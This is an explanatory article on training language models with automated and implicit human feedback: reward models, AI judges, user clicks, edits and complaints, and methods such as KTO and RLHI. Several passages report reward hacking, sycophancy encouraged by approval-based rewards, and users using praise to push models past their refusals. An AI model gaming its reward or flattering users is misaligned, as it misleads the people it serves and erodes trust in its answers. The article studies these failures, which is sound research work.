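# Automated human feedback: training and calibrating AI models without human raters

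## What is automated human feedback?

Automated human feedback is feedback on an AI model's output that developers use in place of a human rater's verdict. It is part of post-training, the stage in which developers turn a language model that can continue a text into one that answers requests well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second *International AI Safety Report* that gains in models' capabilities increasingly come from this stage, although more computing power in the initial training still helps.

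The verdicts used to come mostly from raters paid to score or compare model outputs under written guidelines. Developers can now replace these verdicts with user behavior or with another model's predictions of what a person would say.

A user signal is anything a user does that bears on the quality of an output, such as accepting it, editing it, clicking a thumbs-down, complaining or leaving. Some of these are deliberate ratings. Many are implicit feedback, which people give without meaning to grade anything, as when they rephrase a request or keep a block of suggested code. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study how to learn from clicks, copies and skips. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) uses mouse movements. In a small check on 30 prompts, human judges and the model GPT-4.1 mini both preferred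 answers produced by training with the mouse data to answers produced by training on a reward from text alone.

Predicted judgements come in three forms. A reward model is trained to predict the score or reaction an output would receive. An AI judge is a language model prompted or trained to score or compare outputs in place of a person. A simulated user is a language model that plays the person who made the request and produces the reply or complaint such a person might write.

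Verifiable rewards are a related kind of automatic feedback, computed by a program that, for instance, runs a unit test or matches the output against a known answer. Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (also called the RLHF Book) dates the term "verifiable rewards" to his own group's work in autumn 2024. These rewards are not human feedback, even indirectly, because they don't represent any person's opinion of the output. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that such rewards work only where a program can check the outcome, and that even there they capture a narrow part of quality and leave out helpfulness, safety and tone. Reward models built on preferences apply almost anywhere, but it can be hard to see what they reward, according to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for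 Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026).

### The standard pipeline

Most methods for using automated feedback modify reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) sets out the version of RLHF that later work copied. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. To see how RLHF works, suppose a user asks for a Python function that removes duplicate lines from a file and keeps the remaining lines in their original order.

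The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning. A hired rater writes a good answer to the request, and the model trains to reproduce it. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors using a screening test, and used about 13,000 prompts at this step. This produces the starting version of the policy, which is the model in training, viewed as a rule that gives each possible output a probability.

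Next come comparisons. The policy produces several answers to the request, between four and nine in InstructGPT, and a rater ranks them. Say there are four: a short correct function, a correct function buried in a long lecture, a function that loses the original order, and one that does not run. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, each with a winner and a loser (nine answers yield 36). Developers then fit a reward model to the pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. If r(x, y) is the reward that the model assigns to answer y for request x, the formula gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

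P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. If the short correct function scores 2 points above the one that loses the order, the formula predicts that a rater will prefer it 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. For the pair above, the penalty is 0.13 if the rater agrees and 2.13 if the rater picks the other function, so confident mistakes receive much larger penalties. Only differences between rewards enter the formula, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and a score on its own has no fixed meaning.

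The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers with above-average scores more probable and those with below-average scores less probable. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. This step ran on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The standard pipeline was therefore partly automated from the start, because raters judge only a sample of outputs and the reward model extrapolates their judgements to all the outputs the policy later produces.

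Left alone, the policy would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers hold it back with a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The quantity that training maximises, averaged over prompts and answers, becomes

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where π is the current policy, π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the frozen copy to give a certain answer, the logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 points of reward. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form: it multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales. Take two answers that were equally likely at the start and differ by one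 point of reward. With β at 1 the better one ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other, and with β at 0.1 about 22,000 times, so a great deal hangs on a number that the developers choose. (A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, rearranges the same result to train the policy on pairs directly, without a separate reward model.) Lambert notes that many developers switch the penalty off when they train on verifiable rewards, presumably because a program that checks answers offers fewer errors to exploit than a learned score does.

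The recipe worked well enough that others in the field followed it. Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

### Where automation replaces the rater

An AI judge can replace the human rater at the ranking step. It receives the request for the Python function and two of the answers, and picks the better one. Its choice goes into the same Bradley–Terry fit, and the later steps don't have to change. Training on AI preferences has since become a method in its own right. A judge can also score the policy's answers directly during reinforcement learning, without a reward model. It often does this against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria such as "keeps the original order" and "explains the code briefly". Rubric scores belong with predicted judgements rather than verification because, as *A Cheap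 Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes, rubrics make the reward depend heavily on the quality of the model that checks the criteria.

User signals arrive once the model is in use. The user sees one answer instead of four and pastes it into a project. A few minutes later, the user may come back to complain that the function runs out of memory because the file is 40 gigabytes. The developers then have one reaction to one answer and no ranking, so they must turn the reaction into a score, a pair or a corrected answer before they can use it for training.

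A simulated user supplies that complaint in place of a real user. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a language model write these complaints at three levels of detail: how to fix the answer, what is wrong with it, or only that it is wrong.

With a verifiable reward, a program runs the function on a test file and returns 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong, without using a human rater or a reward model. A function that loses the original order gets a 0 only if someone wrote a test for order.

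### Why developers automate

Rater data is expensive and slow to collect. Lambert describes a typical small contract for comparisons as costing about $500,000 for six weeks of weekly deliveries, and developers can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches because of poor quality. They also need to book raters with mathematics or programming skills weeks ahead. Delays matter more here than in most data collection because comparisons are most useful when they are on-policy, meaning that they concern outputs from the version of the model being updated. (Lambert notes that people use the term more loosely for comparisons, to include outputs from the same family of models.) As the model changes, old comparisons increasingly describe answers it no longer gives.

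An AI judge can label new outputs as fast as the policy writes them, and user signals accumulate as people use the product. In *Lecture 7* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert says the lower price of AI-generated data opened post-training to groups that could not afford human data, though only once models as strong as GPT-4 existed. A chapter summary from the publisher Manning describes AI feedback as less noisy than human feedback but more biased. Collecting more data averages out the noise but does not remove the bias.

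Another reason to automate feedback would hold even if raters were free. Raters did not write the requests, and they follow guidelines that somebody else wrote. No rater could have known about the 40-gigabyte file. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a rater who reads only the prompt may mistake what its author wanted, and they described InstructGPT as aligned to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers. Raters also disagree with each other. Those who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed 72.6% of the time. The RLHF Book questions how far a model tuned to the intentions of data contractors can serve what its eventual users want, and offers implicit feedback, such as a user regenerating an answer or closing the tab, as a potential remedy. This argument favours user signals in particular, because an AI judge prompted with the same guidelines is just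 as removed from what users want.

It is hard for outsiders to tell how far the leading developers have gone in automating human feedback. The RLHF Book reports that AI-written text has largely replaced human-written answers in supervised fine-tuning, but that the shift is less clear-cut for comparisons. The proportion of human to AI comparisons used to train the latest models is not public.

### Every signal is a proxy

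Developers want an output that is good for the person who asked, but none of the signals measures that directly. Liu and colleagues distinguish the true usefulness of an answer, which nobody observes, from the learned reward, which training maximises. A reward model that is accurate on average can still mislead, because training searches for high scores and so tends to find the answers that the reward model overrates. Training also moves the policy towards kinds of answer that were rare or absent in the rated data, where the reward model had the least to learn from. In InstructGPT, reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by raters whose data they had not been trained on, close to the rate at which raters agreed with each other, but Ouyang and colleagues still needed the KL penalty to keep the policy from over-optimising the score.

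Reward hacking is raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Models trained on human preferences can do this by giving repetitive, padded or stylistically exaggerated answers that score well but that people dislike. Sycophancy is telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their interests, and training on user approval encourages it. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* attributes the sycophancy of OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4o update partly to a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

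Wang and colleagues model implicit feedback as a product, Y = Y* × T. Y* is 1 if the user truly liked the answer, and T is 1 if the user was going to act on it at all. The log records only Y, such as whether the user copied the text. Under this model, a copy implies approval, but little can be inferred from a missing copy, since the user may have disliked the answer or may have been satisfied and moved on. T also varies with the kind of request. People copy useful facts and code, but they rarely copy a friendly conversation, even one they enjoyed.

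Don-Yehiya and colleagues give a reason to doubt that user signals and predicted judgements are interchangeable, even though both are proxies for the same thing. They had a model plant an error in answers to 500 difficult prompts, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. Another model then tried to improve each answer, with or without a simulated user's complaint. The complaint raised the share of repaired answers from 86% to 96% for a strong model and from 43% to 78% for a small one. With real complaints from public chat logs, the shares rose from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53%.

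They then looked only at cases in which the version written with the complaint had fixed the fault and the other version had not, and asked a strong AI judge which was better. On the planted errors, the judge chose the repaired answer 55% of the time when the strong model had written both versions and 81% when the small one had. On the real complaints, it did so 34% and 54% of the time. (The judge could also declare a tie, so its failures were not all votes for the faulty answer.) An AI model also decided which answers counted as repaired. It agreed closely with human annotators on the planted errors, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but only weakly on the real complaints, at 0.24, so the planted-error results deserve more trust. The experimenters knew where those errors were, and the judge still failed to choose the repaired answer in nearly half of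 the strong model's cases, which shows that it lacked information the complaint contained. A developer who uses such a judge to decide whether user feedback is worth collecting may wrongly conclude that it is not.

### Two meanings of calibration

The word "calibration" has two uses in this field, and they concern different models.

Confidence calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a model answers 1,000 questions with a stated confidence of 70% each time, it is well calibrated if about 700 of the answers are right and overconfident if only 500 are. Measuring this requires only the facts and the model's stated confidence, not anyone's preferences.

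Judge calibration means adjusting an AI judge's scores to agree with human labels. If a judge passes 80% of a set of answers and people pass 65%, a correction learned from a modest number of human labels can make the two rates agree. Reward models need similar calibration before anyone can read their scores as absolute grades, because the Bradley–Terry formula determines only the differences between scores.

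A judge that matches human raters does not necessarily produce a well-calibrated policy. If the raters prefer a confident tone, a judge in perfect agreement with them will also score that tone higher, and a policy trained on its scores may then learn to sound surer than it should.

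## How reliable are the signals that users leave?

Users rarely click the buttons for rating an answer. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined 40,000 conversations with a Chinese AI assistant and found 65 clicks on the dislike button, compared with about 15,000 cases in which a user repeated or rephrased a request. Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for every answer. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users clicked them in about 2% of conversations, while about 67% of conversations contained a follow-up message whose tone a program could analyze. The heart reactions that Meta has trained on are also rare. AI developers who want a large amount of feedback therefore have to infer it from users' behavior, and most behavior has several possible explanations.

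### What each signal may mean

Users disagree about what a thumbs-down applies to. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) watched 13 eBay users try a prototype feedback form. Even when the screen showed a single generated item, some thought the thumbs rated that item, and others thought they rated the whole feature. Some of those who had to report a serious problem, such as a potentially harmful output, skipped the thumbs and looked for a reporting menu or customer support. A count of thumbs-down clicks may therefore miss some of the worst failures.

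Users accept an output when they copy it, click on it, share it or leave it in their work. Acceptance usually suggests approval, but not always. A programmer may copy a function only to test it, and Hong and colleagues point out that people also share answers to complain about them. Acceptance is better evidence of which output users prefer than of whether they are satisfied. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), likes and viewing time correlated strongly with the satisfaction viewers reported in questionnaires, but the researchers still had difficulty defining an absolute level of satisfaction from behavior alone.

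Edits show where the user saw a problem, but not how much it mattered. *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sentence in Portuguese that calls Portuguese food the best in the world. A system translates it as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese", and a corrector changes "worst" to "best" and "are" to "is". Each edit replaces one word, but the first restores the meaning and the second only fixes the grammar. People also edit correct text to suit their taste, and they leave in errors they don't notice.

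In a conversation, users can react in words. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, went through 223 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 models, and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of them. They sorted the feedback into five types, all of which are open to more than one reading:

- Repeating or rephrasing the request (37 cases). The answer may have been poor, or the user may have noticed that the request was badly worded.
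- Pointing out an error and saying how to fix it (18 cases), as in "No, I wanted…". The "error" may be a new wish that the original request did not mention.
- Pointing out an error without a fix (13 cases), as in "That's incorrect". The user may be the one who is mistaken.
- Asking for clarification (24 cases), as in "Are you sure?". The answer may have left something out, or it may have been good enough to make the user curious.
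- Thanks or praise (9 cases). The user may only be polite, or may be encouraging the model to go on with something it should have refused.

Users normally say nothing after a good answer, and their complaints and requests for more far outnumber their praise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found about 15 negative examples for every positive one when they ran an automatic search over the whole collection. They attribute this to self-interest, since a correction may get the user a better answer and thanks will not.

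Leaving is the hardest signal to interpret, because satisfied users leave too. The preceding messages help explain why a user left. Hong and colleagues found that over 83% of conversations ended immediately after the assistant responded badly to a complaint. They also count a user as skimming if the next message arrives within 30 seconds and in less than 0.15 seconds per character of the answer, which means under 15 seconds for a 100-character answer. They set these thresholds using cases that came just before a click on the dislike button, and a language model checked the matches. Timing alone doesn't show whether a user gave up on the answer or found what they needed in its first line.

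### Can people and programs recognise feedback?

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested how reliably people and models can recognise the five types of feedback. The 2024 study had marked only the messages that contained feedback, but Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Of these, 75 came from the LMSYS collection and 34 from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their chats.

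Two authors both labelled about 54 of the conversations. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it contained positive feedback, negative feedback or none, and 0.60 on the exact type. People who know the guidelines can mostly agree on what counts as feedback, but they agree less on its exact type.

Feedback became more common as conversations went on. In WildChat, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. One reason may be that users stop writing once they get what they want, so the long conversations come from users who are still having problems. The LMSYS conversations can't be used to estimate how common feedback is in general, because the team reused ones in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found it.

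GPT-4o mini did much worse than the human annotators. Given whole conversations and some examples, it correctly decided whether a message contained feedback 41.6% of the time. Always answering "yes" would have scored higher, because about 67% of the messages contained feedback. The model found 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. Its accuracy was 55.4% at separating positive, negative and no feedback, and 49.0% at identifying the exact type. Merging these labels into yes or no cannot lower accuracy, so the team probably counted the yes-or-no results differently. On short extracts with only two user messages, yes-or-no accuracy rose to 81.1%.

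The detector in the 2024 study made similar errors. It flagged 134 passages in the hand-labelled conversations, 58 of them correctly, and missed 43 of the 101 real cases. Current models would probably do better than either detector, but both teams' training experiments depended on the older detectors.

Even so, user reactions are partly predictable. Hong and colleagues asked 26 models to predict whether each of 2,000 answers had received positive or negative feedback, with half in each group. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It recognised 89.1% of the answers that users liked but only 61.5% of those they disliked. The team had used another model to filter out failures that seemed less credible or less representative, so raw reactions are probably harder to predict.

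### When praise rewards the wrong thing

Even genuine praise can be a bad guide for training. In each of the two collections, Liu and colleagues used their detector to find 1,000 requests that led to praise and 1,000 that led to complaints, and they picked another 1,000 at random. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read examples and found that users tended to praise the model for not refusing an improper request.

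In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise also scored lowest on a rubric for prompt quality, at 0.18 against 0.31 for random requests. Many of these users were trying to jailbreak the model, or get it to break its own safety rules, and they used praise to push it further. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise scored highest of the three groups, but only slightly. People came to the LMSYS site largely to test models, which may explain the difference. A developer who trains on praise could teach the model to comply with requests it should refuse, and how large that risk is depends on who uses the product.

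Few complaints followed a refusal. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses in every group and were about as common before complaints as before random messages. Most users who complained seem to have received a poor answer.

### Does it help to know what the complaint was?

Users who complain about a response often say how to fix it. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a plot and then writes, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" A developer could use this message only as a sign that the plot was unsatisfactory, or could train the model to label the axis without a reminder.

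To test whether the content of complaints helps, the team trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on answers written by the stronger GPT-4o mini. The training data came in three versions of 20,000 conversations each. In the first, GPT-4o mini wrote fresh answers to random requests. In the second, it wrote fresh answers to requests whose original answer had drawn a complaint, without seeing the complaint. In the third, it saw both the original answer and the complaint, and wrote an improved answer.

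GPT-4 then graded the trained models on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions that people wrote for the test, and WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real chats. The team used 500 of the WildBench requests. Higher scores are better on both benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Model | Source of chats | Random requests | Requests that drew complaints | Answers that used the complaint |
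|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Vicuna | LMSYS | 6.37 | 6.53 | 6.68 |
| MT-Bench | Vicuna | WildChat | 6.19 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| MT-Bench | Mistral | LMSYS | 6.02 | 5.87 | 5.86 |
| MT-Bench | Mistral | WildChat | 5.96 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| WildBench | Vicuna | LMSYS | 28.90 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| WildBench | Vicuna | WildChat | 28.74 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| WildBench | Mistral | LMSYS | 49.02 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
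| WildBench | Mistral | WildChat | 56.16 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Using the complaint gave the best result in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons but the worst in all four on WildBench. Training on the complaint-based answers lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from its original 26.0, even though a stronger model had written them. The score also fell when the team ignored the content of the feedback and trained Vicuna towards praised answers and away from criticised ones, to 21.3 with the LMSYS data and 24.3 with the WildChat data.

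Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, and that a model trained to infer unstated wishes follows such requests less closely. An example from the 2026 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues shows how this could happen. A user asks for a pasta recipe, then says it should be vegan. The correction is useful to that user, but a model that learns to answer the original request with a vegan recipe adds a condition that most people don't want. The 2026 team had a model sort real complaints, and it classified only 47.9% as applying to everyone who made the same request. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of these decisions. The training data in the 2025 experiments included both kinds of complaints.

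Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the grading instead. Liu and colleagues had also used a reward model to compare the two kinds of new answer directly. It preferred the answer that used the complaint in 48% of LMSYS cases when the complaint was included in its input, and in 19% when it was not. The AI judge in the 2026 experiments often missed genuine repairs and tended to favour changes of style. Even very little feedback can help, since in the same experiments telling a small model only that something was wrong raised its repair rate from 49% to 60%.

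This explains the poor results in direct comparisons well, but it explains the drop on WildBench less convincingly. The 2026 team had models revise individual answers and did not train any model on the results. A revised answer can be right for the user who complained and still be bad training data for answering other users.

The evidence for training on praise is also weaker than it looks. In the 2024 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on about 8,400 examples that had drawn positive feedback, and GPT-4 rated the result better than the original model 78% of the time. When they trained on a random sample of chats of equal number, the figure was 75%. The original model had not been trained as a chat assistant, so most of the gain probably came from training on chats of any kind.

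### Star ratings and searches at eBay

An earlier experiment with a random control had found the same problem in machine translation. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) studied 148,000 star ratings that eBay users had given to about 69,000 product titles, translated from English into Spanish by the company's system. Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again. Their average ratings did not correlate with the users' ratings (−0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The users may have been rating the product, the photo or their experience of the purchase.

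The annotators were not a reliable standard either, as the kappa for their agreement with each other was only 0.12. In one case, the users seem to have rated the translation more accurately. The title listed two bean varieties, Purple King and Green Top Crop, which the translation jumbled into the equivalent of "purple and green Top Crop King". The annotators gave it 4.66 stars on average, while the users gave it 1.

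Training directly on the star ratings did not improve the system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Real and randomised ratings led to the same score, slightly below that of the untrained system. Training only on five-star titles raised BLEU from 28.4 to 34.4, but a random selection of the same size raised it to 34.2, so nearly all of the gain came from seeing product titles, whatever their rating.

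Search behavior was more useful. When a customer typed a query in Spanish, eBay translated it into English, found matching products and showed their titles in Spanish. The researchers collected about 164,000 cases in which the customer clicked a title, and rewarded the system for using the customer's words in the translated title. Someone who searches for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) should see "candado" in the title rather than "cerradura", another word for lock. Customers want to find the product, so they have little reason to type anything misleading.

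The score for matching the query rose from 46% to 68%, compared with 63% for training on the same titles without this reward. BLEU improved only from 34.39 to 34.52, so most of the extra gain was in the quantity the researchers had chosen to reward. They had to combine the reward with ordinary translation training, because otherwise the system would have learned to produce titles containing only the query's words. Implicit feedback did better than deliberate ratings here because it was closely tied to a task the translation was supposed to help with.

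### Eyes, mice and brain signals

Some signals need no deliberate action. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, 59 crowd workers asked models 1,336 questions while a website recorded their mouse movements and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. Reward models given only the text were about 55% accurate at predicting which of two answers a worker preferred. Adding mouse and gaze data raised accuracy to 64%, but this figure is inflated because the researchers chose the 50 most useful measurements partly by using the same comparisons they then tested on. With all the measurements, accuracy was 61%.

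Mouse data was more useful than webcam data, partly because people have to move the mouse to scroll through long answers. When the researchers used the predictions to train eight small language models, mouse data raised the average quality score by 0.35 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.12 for text alone. Adding gaze data cut the gain to 0.19, probably because the webcam estimates were noisy. Brain signals are further from everyday use. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) describes error-related potentials, involuntary electrical responses in the brain when a person notices a mistake. Many systems that use them need calibration for each user.

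### What better feedback forms can repair

A better feedback form can reduce misunderstandings about deliberate ratings, though it can't clarify an ambiguous click on "copy". Frik and colleagues inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback. Many others had lightly adapted a general satisfaction survey or bug report. The forms almost always asked what had gone wrong and much less often what had gone right. The researchers then had 24 eBay staff evaluate some of the existing forms, and used the findings to design the prototype they showed the 13 users.

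Small choices of wording and layout changed what users thought they were reporting. Most participants were unsure whether they could select more than one listed problem, or wrongly assumed that they could not. Some thought a text box labelled "Do you have any other feedback?" was only for problems missing from the list. Participants understood "unsafe" mainly as physical danger, so a developer would be wrong to count those reports as complaints about harassment. A five-star scale did not help. One participant said it had "too many shades of gray", and it was unclear what the stars referred to.

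Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs but naming the feature or output being rated. A click should open a list of six to eight plainly worded options, with "Other" at the end and an instruction to choose all that apply, followed by a text box for details. Everything beyond the thumb should be optional, because users who think they must explain their rating may leave without submitting it. A separate "Report a problem" link would serve people who see the thumbs as too trivial for a serious complaint, and giving users a few seconds to withdraw a rating would remove some accidental ones.

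These changes address what a rating means and how much detail comes with it. The researchers did not test whether the resulting data agrees better with expert judgement or trains a better model. They also asked every participant to report an imagined problem, so the study can't show whether the many users who never respond would do so with a better form.

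## How are user reactions turned into training?

Even a well-designed feedback button collects a rating of only one answer, but the standard training pipeline needs two answers to the same request, one preferred over the other. Developers can change the training objective to accept single ratings, or they can construct the missing half of the pair. A newer approach, which needs neither ratings nor pairs, compares the probabilities a model gives to the words of its answer before and after it reads the user's next message, then adjusts the model word by word.

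Several of these methods build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), the shortcut that trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward model. DPO tracks how far training has moved the model on each answer, using the log-ratio

r(x, y) = log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where π is again the model in training and π₀ its frozen copy. An answer that has become twice as likely has a log-ratio of 0.69, and one that has become half as likely has −0.69. The loss for a pair is −log σ(β · (r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))), so training raises the winner relative to the loser.

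### Thumbs without pairs

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, replace the missing second answer with a baseline. The name is short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The loss for one answer is

- λ_D · (1 − σ(β · (r − z₀))) if the user liked it, and
- λ_U · (1 − σ(β · (z₀ − r))) if the user disliked it.

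The baseline z₀ is the KL divergence between the current model and the frozen copy, which is roughly how much more likely the model's typical outputs have become. Computing it exactly would require generating new outputs at every step. KTO instead pairs each request in a small batch with the answer to a different request, averages the log-ratios and replaces a negative average with zero. Without the baseline, a model could lower its loss through a crude change that makes many answers more likely, including the liked ones. Such a change also raises z₀, so the loss does not improve.

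With β at 0.1 and both weights at 1, a liked answer has a loss of 0.5 if its log-ratio equals the baseline and 0.12 if its log-ratio is 20 higher. Answers near the baseline affect training most, and an answer 60 above or below it has only about 1% as much effect. Under KTO, the model therefore learns little from examples that are very easy or very hard for it. This helps when a hard example is a misclick, but the model may also fail to learn from unusual answers that were rated correctly.

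The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for uneven numbers of likes and dislikes. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving liked answers a total weight between 1 and 1.5 times that of disliked ones. If complaints outnumber praise by 15 to 1, as in the chats that Don-Yehiya and colleagues searched, each liked answer should have 15 to 22.5 times the weight of a disliked one under this rule. Developers can give disliked answers more total weight when avoiding bad outputs matters more, as with toxic language.

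KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the liked answers. In another test, a model trained with KTO on only one answer from each pair scored 50.0 on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 40.0 for DPO with full pairs.

A theoretical argument also favours KTO over DPO when users disagree. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. With β at 0.1, the best policy under DPO is still more likely to write B than A if the starting model was more than about 58 times as likely to write B. A KTO update moves the model towards A, provided likes and dislikes carry equal weight.

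KTO needs only a log of requests, answers and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. It assumes that liked answers are good and disliked ones are bad. The eBay ratings show that this is risky. Ethayarajh and colleagues did not test the assumption on real user ratings. They mostly took existing preference pairs and labelled the winners good and the losers bad, which they acknowledge is naive because both answers in a pair may be good. In a deployed product, users also choose which answers to rate, and KTO does not correct for that.

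### Edits as preferences

A user who edits a model's draft supplies a second answer with no extra effort. Coactive learning pairs the two versions and treats the edited text as preferred to the draft. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) adapted this older idea to language models. The developer has to store both versions, so the method suits products such as email editors, where people revise text in place.

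The edit only has to improve the draft on average, whereas it would have to be the best possible answer if the model simply copied it. Suppose the draft is worth 4 points to the user, the edit 5.5 and the ideal text 10. The edit closes a quarter of the gap between the draft and the ideal, so the theory assigns it an α of 0.25. Tucker and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the model's answers fall short of the ideal, averaged over time. The limit is proportional to 1/α, so it is four times as high for these edits as for perfect ones. Edits that make the text worse add to the limit directly.

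The CoRLL algorithm samples one or more drafts, shows the user the one the current model rates highest, records the user's edit and updates the model with DPO. The edit can introduce something the model doesn't already write, whereas a rater in an ordinary paired comparison can only choose between two of the model's own answers.

Recruiting people to edit thousands of drafts would have cost too much, so the researchers used an expert model as the editor. To keep the feedback weak, the editor sampled five alternatives and returned the first that beat the draft. On a summarisation task, GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original 67% of the time, compared with 56% after training on ordinary comparisons. For a general assistant, the figures were 59% and 54%. The results barely changed when the editor had to return an edit even if it could not improve the draft. In that test, the share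 of edits that made the text worse rose as the model improved, to over 35% on summaries and over 45% on assistant answers.

That tolerance for error is encouraging, but the simulation favours edits because the expert had been trained on the task's own preference data, and the pairs included text that reflected some of that skill. Human editors also add knowledge, but not all their edits are improvements, and a draft they accept unchanged produces no pair for coactive learning.

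### Rewriting the failed answer

Chat users seldom edit the model's answer. They say what is wrong and leave the model to fix it. A developer can have a model write the improved version and treat it as preferred over the original.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Meta called reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). The researchers had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat. About 27% opened a conversation, 40% made a new request, 27% returned to an earlier request with some feedback, and only 1% expressed praise. For each message with feedback, the model revises the answer that prompted it, and the revision and the original form a pair for DPO. A reward model discards revisions that score below the original, and a further filter removes pairs of low overall quality. During training, the request also includes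 a short description of the user's preferences, drawn from their earlier chats.

Jin and colleagues did not want to train on WildChat's GPT answers, so they kept the users' messages and had Llama-3.1-8B write new answers to fit around them. The users' complaints, however, were about the GPT answers. A user who complained that an example was missing may now appear to be responding to an answer that includes one.

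To measure what the complaints contributed, the researchers also trained a model on rewrites produced without seeing the complaint or the original answer. OpenAI's o3 compared each model's answers with the original ChatGPT answers on conversations from 100 held-out users. The untrained Llama won 32.5% of the comparisons, the model trained on uninformed rewrites won 46.3%, and the model trained on complaint-guided rewrites won 52.0%. About 70% of the gain therefore did not depend on what users had said. The complaints helped mainly with users like those who had written them. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares answers to general requests with reference answers, the two trained models scored almost the same, at 35.2% and 34.7% after a correction for length.

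Removing the filter had an even larger effect, shrinking the gain on the user-based test from 23.4 points to 2.5. RLHI therefore needs a reward model accurate enough to identify which complaints led to better answers.

*DRIFT* manages without one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, start from WildChat conversations in which GPT-4 had detected dissatisfaction (12%) or satisfaction (5%). They first train on 491 pairs in which a user became satisfied after a revision. Then they repeat a cycle:

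1. Take the real answer that the user disliked as the loser.
2. Show the current model the conversation, including the complaint, and ask for a better answer. This becomes the winner.
3. Train on the pairs with DPO, and use the updated model to write new winners in the next round.

When a model is trained on its own outputs, the winning and losing answers grow more alike as it improves, which leaves less to learn from. This design preserves the difference by keeping a real failure as the losing answer. It assumes, without checking, that the new answer is better. The old answers came from another model, so some of the difference may also be stylistic.

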